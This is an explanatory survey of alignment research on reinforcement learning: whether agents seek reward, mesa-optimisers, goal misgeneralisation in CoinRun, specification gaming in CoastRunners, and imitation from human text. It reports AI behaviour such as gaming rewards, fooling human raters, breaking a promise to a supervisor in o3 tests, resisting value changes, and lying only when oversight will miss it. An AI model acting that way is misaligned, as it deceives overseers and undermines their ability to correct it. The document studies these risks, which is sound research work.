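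Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot wasn't acting to get the button pressed, so there was no such motive for training to strengthen. Turner expects the robot to leave the button alone even if it later becomes clever enough to understand it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that less rubbish would then end up in the bin. He thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

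Turner argues that training can select for high reward without favouring agents that want reward. His example is evolution, which selected for the spread of genes, although few people have that as their goal. Selection for reward also selects equally for everything that reliably goes with it. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red objects will all do equally well.

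Turner restricted his claim to algorithms that directly adjust the probabilities of actions, like the one that trained the simulated mouse. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. His critics think this restriction leaves out too many algorithms. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is closer to Dewey's picture than the mouse is. Even the kind of algorithm Turner had in mind might train a network that learns to make such plans internally.

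The robot might also seize the button without wanting reward. Quintin Pope remarked to Turner that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Bostrom described this motive of goal preservation, and it could reverse the choice in the worked example just as a desire for reward would. Turner's essay does show that the claim that an agent will desire reward needs an argument about training, because it doesn't follow from the definition of RL. Dewey's argument remains sound for agents that plan for reward, but he assumed that RL would produce them.

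Some critics of the wider risk argument complain that its defenders switch to RL agents when pressed. A defender describes a machine with a goal about the world, and when a critic asks why such an intelligent machine would pursue that goal to an absurd result, the defender answers with an agent that seizes its reward button. The footnote in which Muehlhauser and Helm excluded RL agents partly supports this complaint, since agents they excluded cannot be used to defend their conclusions. Still, Dewey had made RL agents his main subject a year earlier at the same institute, so it would be unfair to call them an afterthought. His argument assumes that training makes an agent want reward, while theirs assumes that designers will fail to write down the right goal, and evidence for one assumption does not support the other. In a later defence of his own essay, Turner recalls that in 2022 prominent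 writers, including Yudkowsky, still predicted disaster from reward maximisation as if it followed from the definition of RL.

### Learned optimisers

If Turner is right, a trained agent may still have a goal that nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the standard analysis of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper that MIRI supported. They distinguish what a system is good for from what it aims at. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but the cap doesn't look for ways to keep water in. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

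A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for network settings that earn high reward. It may find a network that is also an optimiser, for instance one that compares plans before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the reward, and the mesa-objective is whatever the network uses to compare its plans. The programmers never specify the mesa-objective and know only that it led to good results in training.

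"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the reward match what the designers want, and inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the reward. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the door-seeking agent would go to a door, and the red-seeking agent would go just as skilfully to the furniture.

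Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who use contraception. They call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to stand up to close scrutiny. They say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. They are most concerned about a mesa-optimiser that understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other goal.

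### The CoinRun experiment

An agent can also acquire the wrong goal without any internal search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This happened even though the reward was correct and had always been for the coin. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but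 pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

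More varied training largely prevents the fault. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went after the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that proposed two reward functions and let a person choose between them. After further training on the chosen function, their agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. In all these cases the researchers knew which coincidence had misled the agent. The trainers of a more general system would have to anticipate many such coincidences, including some that appear only after deployment.

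Other tests suggest that the agent may not have learned a single goal. The agent in CoinRun has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The estimating part gave high values to positions near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the part that chooses actions moved the agent through it each of the 114 times the agent got there, even though the estimating part gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

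In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and came to treat keys as if they were valuable in themselves. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues showed that a correct reward can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal, though they state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The work also provides little evidence on whether a more intelligent agent would come to want reward, because a small network trained only on images from a game has hardly any opportunity to learn what a reward signal is.

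### Do trained models seek reward?

A language model has read about reward signals before its RL begins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a summary of joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether this leads it to pursue reward. A model trying to satisfy its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, behaves exactly like one trying to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader favors one coding style and users favor another, and trained the second on documents in which these preferences are swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader favors, the model is trying to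 satisfy the grader.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied this test to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. It reports that, averaged over fourteen coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. The model's preferences between other authorities changed much less.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had broken its promise close to 87 per cent of the time even before it read the invented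 documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty. Dewey's reward maximiser would behave in the same way.

These results don't establish that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They tested only a narrow range of tasks. Turner still predicts that standard RL will not produce a reward optimiser. He would count a model as one only if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in many contexts, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only a tiny fraction of some 33,000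 trials. He also distinguishes reward optimisation from finding unintended ways to score well on a task, which recent models often do.

Others think reward is too narrow a description of what models are coming to pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take some closely related motives seriously. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published that May, describes these as motives "centered on performing well in training and evaluations". It judges that current models' misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly fits this description.

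Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and has withdrawn one of his original arguments, which assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training and would have acquired other values by the time it found out. This is plausible for a pure RL agent like the one in CoinRun. But a language model already has the concept of reward when RL begins, so training can strengthen any thoughts it has about getting more of it. It has also read many stories in which clever AIs do whatever it takes to get reward, and may come to see itself as one of them. In this respect, learning from human text may make a model harder to align. Turner suggests checking whether reward optimisation, if it ever appears, also appears in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI.

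## The difficulty of writing a reward that captures human values

The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. For most of what people want from a machine, nobody even has a correct reward. A program can easily check whether a game character has touched a coin, but not whether a nurse has been kind. MIRI's writers believed that human values are too complicated to write down by hand, even for skilled programmers, and that a version with one part missing could be almost worthless.

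### Complexity and fragility

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) responds to people who, on first hearing of the problem, proposed a simple design and thought it would work. Yudkowsky considered the problem solvable, but only by a machine that learned human values in detail.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the claim that human values are complex in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Pi is simple in this sense, but on this view no short program could sort good futures from bad ones. Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. Many of these would need long definitions of their own. A program that rewarded friendship, for instance, would have to distinguish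 it from flattery. Arbital's article acknowledges that nobody can establish the claim definitively without first settling what makes something valuable.

Fragility is the further claim that leaving out one part of human values can ruin the result. LessWrong compares this to getting nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to the friend. An AI that respected every human value except novelty might have everyone repeat a single perfect experience for ever.

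The comparison is too strong as a general rule. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile only while somebody is still defining them, and fairly robust once they are fully specified. An AI that pursued all of them plus some odd extra goal would still make a good world, as long as the extra goal had little weight. A commenter on the post adds that a value can be preserved even if nobody aims for it. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it, and an AI might leave people their autonomy because autonomy is useful for other things they value. The danger is therefore greatest when the AI's goal leaves out something that people value for its own sake and that none of the included values protects. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats the dispute as a mathematical question about how similar two goals must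 be for an agent that maximises one to also do well by the other.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed a way to avoid writing values down. Engineers would train a simple system to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and a superintelligent machine would then try to maximise the happiness this system recognised. In a draft chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. The pictures would take far fewer resources to make than happy people, and the system might classify them as happiness.

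In an email titled *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario inconsistent because it requires a machine that is clever enough to rule the world but cannot distinguish a smiley face from a human being. He expected that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer would. In his example, a machine learns from three human smiles, which its trainers mark as positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars, which they mark as negative. It later encounters new human smiles and tiny smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as positive fits all fifteen training examples, and so does a rule that also counts smiley faces. The machine can distinguish a smile from a smiley face, but Yudkowsky thought more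 computing power would not help it decide whether the difference matters, because the new pictures don't contain that information.

Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and mostly solve it. They understand one another because they broadly agree on how to classify things. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people when it learns a concept would come to share this consensus, and people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He had also dropped the fixed recogniser two years earlier, in a 2004 design where human agreement trains the machine's idea of happiness, which then supplies the reward for its actions. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might count tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

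Hibbard was surely right that a very capable machine could learn what people mean by "happy", and Matthew Barnett has since argued that GPT-4 made specifying values much easier for this reason. Hibbard was also entitled to ask Yudkowsky to criticise his newer design and not the one he had abandoned. But in that design, the part that hands out reward must also apply the concept as people would, even to objects that no trainer has seen and that the machine has built because they score well. Human consensus would exclude the loudspeakers, but only if the machine had learned that consensus in training and not a simpler substitute. Neither man had evidence about how such a system would generalise.

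Hibbard also listed precautions for a fairer test of his ideas. The machine should score a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It should average happiness across people, so that it gains nothing by just changing the number of people. It should also weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Each rule closes a loophole that Hibbard foresaw. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

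In the same emails, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that what he would call reinforcement learning was not adequate for intelligence, and that Hibbard was "too hung up" on it. The smiley-face example was therefore an objection to one proposal for using RL, not a forecast that RL would produce superintelligence.

By 2012 Hibbard had accepted the flaw in his original plan. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he compared learning human values to translating languages. Programs that follow linguists' rules translate badly, while programs that learn statistically from large samples of real language do better, so a machine might learn values from people's behaviour in a similar way. But learning human values takes a powerful AI, and an AI must already know them to be safe. He proposed to start with a system that only observes people and builds a model of each one. A second system would then act, judging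 possible futures by asking the modelled people to rate them from 0 to 1. It would have to use people's values as they stood at the start, since otherwise it could raise its score by making people easier to please.

### Why examples leave the goal open

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why easily made imitations tend to score higher than real humans. Hibbard's original score depends on the number of smiling human figures, but not on their size or whether they matter morally. Ordinarily, a high count would still mean many happy people, since nearly everything that smiles like a human is a human. This stops being true when a machine maximizes the count. With 70 tonnes of material and one point per figure, it could make 1,000 figures at 70 kilograms each, or 70 million at one gram each. If the designer adds a minimum weight of 50 kilograms, the highest-scoring plan is to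 make 1,400 mannequins.

Soares thinks further patches would fail in the same way. If the designer requires real humans, the machine may drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch rules out one way of getting a high count, and the machine then looks for the next easiest way.

Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats either, but engineers can train a system to recognise them from labelled pictures. Soares considers teaching a system values in the same way, using outcomes labelled good or bad. He recalls a well-known parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on photographs from the original set but badly on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness.

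A set of labelled outcomes might include many happy people with high ratings and many suffering people with low ones. It would probably not include a lifelike doll that proclaims its happiness, labelled worthless, because hardly anyone would think of adding one. All the people in the examples are alive and have brains. Suppose ten yes-or-no features like these never vary in the data. The right concept of a good outcome might require any combination of them, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, concepts fit the labels equally well.

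The machine could ask its operators which concept they meant, but it would need some idea of which questions were important. Soares imagines a machine that asks about wind patterns for the first week and elevation for the second, and doesn't ask about brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. He suggests that a machine with a good enough model of people could work out that they care more about brains than wind patterns. The hard part would be building it to use that knowledge correctly.

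Two further problems would remain even with good labels. First, a machine might learn to value diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four others. If it then adopted a theory of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, it might no longer find any "carbon atoms" in its model of the world. Second, a machine that valued smiling dolls might foresee that further training would make it value them less and produce fewer. It would then have a reason to remove the part of itself that learns.

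### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives a vivid example of a score that does not match its purpose. It describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

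The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It often caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) gave the term its usual definition, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

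Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to the points it earned along the way, which designers often add because an agent may never reach a distant goal by chance. Such points can change which behaviour scores best unless the points for each step equal the change in some measure of progress. For example, a boat could earn one point for every metre it gets closer to the finish and lose one for every metre it falls back. A full circle would then earn nothing, provided later rewards are not discounted.

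That repair is easy once somebody has seen the boat circling, but it may not work for tasks with no simple measure of progress. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a weak learning algorithm may never find the flaw in a reward, while a strong one may find an intricate way to exploit it, so an accurate reward matters more as algorithms improve. The same ability to find unexpected solutions is useful when the reward is right, and they attribute AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol to it.

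Human judges can help, but an agent can exploit their mistakes too. Researchers were training a simulated hand to grasp an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it looked to the rater as if it were grasping the object.

### What the agent cannot know

A person who found the lagoon might circle in it for fun, but would know that this wasn't the point of a race. The agent couldn't know this, because it started from random settings and had no experience of races or of what their designers intend. Its only information about the purpose of the game was the score, and circling earned a high score. A cleverer agent that still learned only from CoastRunners would probably circle more efficiently.

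OpenAI's suggested remedies all use information from outside the game. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could rate its attempts. Or it could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from what they share, such as the fact that races usually reward finishing. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained this way on many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road is unimportant even where it is dangerous.

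As the orthogonality thesis implies, an agent that learned about people would still need a reason to act on what it knew. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes this as the return of the "literal genie", which grants a wish as worded rather than as meant. Researchers who work on language models often treat this worry as a joke, since a chatbot asked to help make paperclips doesn't try to turn the planet into paperclips. Byrnes expects the failure to come back with RL agents because their reward functions are written in code rather than in a language whose ordinary meaning the agent already follows.

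### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Interest in RL agents revived in 2025. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI is running out of human data good enough to improve it. They also argue that imitation alone probably cannot take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years. As an example, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

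Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure an action's consequences in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a person's report that a cake was tasty. Human raters usually judge an answer before anyone has seen its effects, so an agent trained on their ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue.

No single measurement could serve every user, so a neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit each user's goal. If the user typed "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. In its simplest form, such a reward could be a weighted sum:

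r = w₁ × (hours of sleep) + w₂ × (steps taken) − w₃ × (resting heart rate)

The system learns at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for behaviour that maximises r. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to make the user more satisfied. If a user who is walking a lot complains of exhaustion, the system might lower w₂ and raise w₁. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

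Silver and Sutton think this could make a bad reward correctable. If a system started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. But they write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also warn that people would have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone for long periods, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

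### Harm that nobody notices

Byrnes agrees with much of their forecast but thinks their plan for the reward would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he points out that an agent could raise its user's step count by forcing them to exercise, or by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent whose reward was a Spanish exam result in five years' time could bribe or threaten the examiner. Choosing or weighting such rewards more cleverly doesn't help if every option is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it.

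The feedback at the upper level is supposed to catch these failures, but Byrnes's main objection is that feedback can only respond to what it detects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, his short talk of December 2025, argues that a penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one. The same limit applies to signs of human concern, since people show no concern about harm they don't know of.

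Suppose an agent has 100 chances to lie, and its overseers would catch 90 of the lies and miss the other 10. The agent would lose 10 points for each lie they caught and gain 1 point for each lie they missed.

| Behaviour | Lies missed | Lies caught | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lies | 10 | 90 | −890 |
| Lies only when it will not be caught | 10 | 0 | 10 |

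The selective liar earns the highest reward. A larger penalty doesn't change its lead over the honest agent. Better detection narrows the lead, but the selective liar would still be one point ahead if overseers caught 99 lies in 100. This assumes that the agent knows which lies are safe. If it told just one lie that was caught, the penalty would cancel everything it had gained, and a heavier penalty would make honesty the better choice.

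In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a more capable agent would get better at judging whether it would be caught. He recommends that overseers set traps as a check, but thinks an agent that fell into one would mainly learn to recognise traps. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave his cell once the guards are gone and the gate is open. Byrnes expects similar behaviour from any agent whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour and the effects of that behaviour.

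Byrnes's confidence is harder to justify than the problem he describes. He grants that RL algorithms don't generally find the behaviour with the highest possible reward, so training might never produce the selective liar even if it would earn the most. In Turner's account of training, reward can strengthen deceptive thinking only if the agent has already deceived somebody and benefited. A commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* told Byrnes that one of his main arguments supported "this might happen" and not "this is doomed". Paul Christiano has suggested making the reward function smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants of similar ability might stop an agent from drifting far towards deception, but he doubts that they could catch everything or remove its motivation to break rules when it could get away with it.

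Another commenter asked Byrnes whether developers would have to solve specification gaming anyway to build very capable systems. He expected them to fix visible cheating without new ideas, by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again, as they would with the circling boat. This stops working if an agent can foresee the correction and hide the behavior that would prompt it. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. In an earlier talk, he had asked whether the threat people see in AIs that don't yet exist is "something we are putting on them". Byrnes answered that Sutton himself had predicted future agents' abilities in his essay by reasoning about their algorithms, and that the same kind of reasoning applies to their motives.

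### Work on reward design since 2025

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a seed round of reportedly about a billion dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. This goes further than the 2025 essay, which proposed building on today's technology and using human feedback to adjust the reward. To turn "help me learn Spanish" into a reward, a network has to interpret the request, and it is unclear how it would learn to do that without any human data.

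One possible answer is to let a language model judge the agent. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that companies already train chatbots this way, with one model scoring another's answers against a written set of principles. This weakens Byrnes's contrast between code and natural language, since the reward then depends partly on the ordinary meanings of words. Byrnes had already responded to the general idea in a footnote to his reply to Silver and Sutton. He wrote that a learning system inside the reward function may change how an agent games its reward, but the agent could still game it.

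Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on RL typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Teaching may be changing a little. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), are devoted to the subject of reward. They open with King Midas and call reward hacking a chief concern of AI alignment. *Physics of RL*, a study of a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied RL makes an agent more likely to reason about reward itself. If this holds for real systems, it would matter for Silver and Sutton's agents, which would learn from a very wide range of tasks.

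Byrnes looks to the human brain for a better reward. He thinks the brain also learns by reinforcement, with pain and hunger among its built-in signals, yet most people care about others. In *Reward Function Design*, he cites human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. He believes these instincts respond partly to a person's own thoughts and not only to visible behaviour, so someone can feel guilty about a lie nobody has discovered. Byrnes has hypotheses about how this works but no design an engineer could use. In July 2026 he was still developing the idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

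## What a model gains by learning from human text

If nobody can write a good reward, a designer might instead train the machine to act as a person would. MIRI's researchers considered this before language models made it practical.

### Imitation as an open problem

In MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning, Taylor and colleagues considered a machine that stops to ask somebody whenever it is unsure what people want. In the extreme version of this idea, the machine's whole objective would be to do whatever a trusted human would have done after some time to think. If this worked, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had the machine's abilities.

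To train a machine to imitate a person, researchers needed a measurable score that always rises as the imitation improves. A badly defined score might reward the machine for operating on the person's brain to find out what the person would have done. They considered training a second network to distinguish the machine's answers from the person's, but if that network could detect errors in grammar and not in content, the machine would learn only to write grammatical sentences. They also doubted that imitation would work for the hardest tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a machine might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

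Their test problem was a system that answers questions in ordinary language as a particular person would, after training on that person's earlier answers. A chatbot is similar, and the penalty in pretraining is roughly the kind of score they wanted. Suppose that after "a pot of", 60 per cent of writers put "tea" and 40 per cent put "coffee". If the network gives "tea" a probability of q and "coffee" the rest, its average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is 0.98 when q is 0.9 and 0.69 when q is 0.5. The minimum is 0.67, when q is exactly 0.6, so the network does best by matching how often people write each word.

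An agent rewarded with 1 for each correct guess would do best to say "tea" every time. It would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an agent that matched the writers' frequencies. Reward therefore favours the single highest-scoring action, while prediction preserves the range of what people do. If almost nobody would try a plan, a good imitator will almost never try it either, even if the plan is very effective. This gives some support to what MIRI's speaker hoped in 2016, that an imitator would mostly stick to fairly normal strategies.

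Pretraining still doesn't meet the agenda's requirements. The network imitates everyone who wrote the text, including people who were careless or lying, rather than a single trusted person who has thought the matter over. Taylor and colleagues also wanted a statistical guarantee that the system would eventually give good answers every time. A low average penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a disastrous answer to one question in a million hardly changes the average.

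### Early comparisons with reinforcement learning

Byrnes's 2019 essay *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* considers a system that learns only by prediction, without RL. RL training adjusts an agent's knowledge and actions together, based on what the actions bring about. Training by prediction produces something closer to a bare model of the world, and it doesn't select outputs for their effects. Byrnes asked whether such a system might manipulate people into giving it files full of zeros, which are very easy to predict. He thought it wouldn't, because each correction only makes the network better at predicting text already collected, so training would not reinforce any attempt at manipulation. He later became less sure of this argument.

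Prediction also removes the need for a reward tailored to the task. To train a question-answering machine by RL, somebody has to reward good answers, but often nobody can yet answer the most valuable questions. The machine might also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes or make self-fulfilling predictions. With a predictive model, the designers can wait until after training to decide how to use its knowledge.

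Byrnes's third difference is that a model trained on human writing picks up human concepts and norms. He imagines asking it how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. A good answer must be a cure that works and that people would plausibly look for. A brilliant biologist with alien motives might instead exploit a loophole in the definition of "cure", much as Soares's machine would make mannequins to raise its count of smiling figures.

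Byrnes claimed safety only for a system that would only answer questions, train on data its designers chose in advance, and learn nothing more once in use. Most chatbots and agents built since then don't meet these conditions, because they undergo RL and can take actions. He also noticed that a predictor tends to report what flawed humans would say rather than what is true. He later added a note to the essay saying that he is no longer excited about this direction.

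In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger, then at MIRI, discussed a proposal to train RL agents in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, as human evolution may have done. Hubinger thought it would be very hard to predict what agents would learn there. If the world rewarded them for following instructions, they might become sincerely obedient, or they might obey only because it helped them get resources. They might also learn to cooperate with one another but not with people, just as people might not cooperate with very different aliens.

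In another proposal, a person answers questions with a model's help, and the model learns to imitate the answers they produce together. The person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the model would end up imitating an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Hubinger hoped the result would be safe because all the planning skill would come from humans whom the designers had chosen and instructed.

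No real training run reaches that limit. A model could imitate well in training while pursuing some aim of its own, so Hubinger's proposal also had people regularly inspect it for deception. Hubinger warned that the inspections might fail if the model had already learned to hide what it was doing. In the terms of "Risks from Learned Optimization", imitation makes outer alignment easier but leaves inner alignment unsolved. Hubinger also pointed out that a model might become an agent by imitating people, since people are agents.

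In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jan Leike (2022) recalled that a few years earlier, training RL agents from scratch on a wide range of games had seemed to be the path to general AI. Such agents would have pursued simple scores, such as winning or surviving, and would have known little about human values. Their designers would have had to teach them about people as well as give them a suitable objective. Language models already know a great deal about what people value, though knowing this does not mean they care about it. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike again counted language models among the developments favourable to alignment.

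Leike was defending OpenAI's own plan, so he had a reason to be hopeful. But he had also worked on learning rewards for RL agents in 2018, which makes him a good source on what people in the field expected. He aimed only to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people could, and he wrote that aligning systems smarter than humans would look very different from aligning the models of the time.

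### How observation becomes behaviour

In 2025, when Byrnes was mainly worried about future RL agents, his *Foom & Doom 2* gave a more detailed account of why models trained on text have generally seemed nice. Pretraining makes a network more likely to write the words it has observed in the same context, without any desire to imitate. Byrnes thinks nothing in the human brain works like this, because predicting speech is separate from speaking. People copy one another only when something motivates them to. A boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, and avoid it if someone he despises does.

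Suppose an RL agent with no built-in social feelings watches a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. It learns that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds his being there. It will join the queue only if it already wants ice cream, or something that ice cream would help it get. It may also work out what Ahmed wants and believes without caring about him, as a hunter does with a deer. Most human onlookers would also feel a slight urge to fit in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looked sad. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which an RL agent would lack unless somebody built them into its reward. A base model can write about people queuing politely without such drives, because people in its training text usually queue politely.

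Learning from human text affects how much an observer can conclude from a model's good behaviour. People are rarely kind as the first step in a plot, so kind characters in human writing mostly stay kind. Byrnes illustrates the point with pie charts, to which the numbers here are an invented addition. Suppose 60 per cent of a base model's behaviour is kind and would stay kind, 2 per cent is kind only until there is a chance to gain from betrayal, and the other 38 per cent is rude or incoherent. Human raters can train away the 38 per cent, but they can't distinguish the two kinds of kindness. Afterwards about 97 per cent of the behaviour is reliably kind and 3 per cent is treacherous, which is still a ratio of 30 to 1. That ratio came from the text, and the raters could not have created it.

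Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a current language model's competent behaviour to imitation and 1 per cent to later training. To support this, he guesses the probability that a model would produce a difficult mathematical proof at each stage of training. It might be 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after RL based on human or AI ratings, and 30 per cent after RL on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining would account for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 per cent of the improvement, which is slightly below his figure of 99 per cent.

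The exact percentage matters less than the choice of scale. Most of those 47 factors of ten come from learning to write mathematics instead of gibberish. On an ordinary scale, the later training raises the model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 10. The logarithmic calculation shows where most of the model's ability comes from, but a small change on that scale could still greatly affect what the model uses its ability for.

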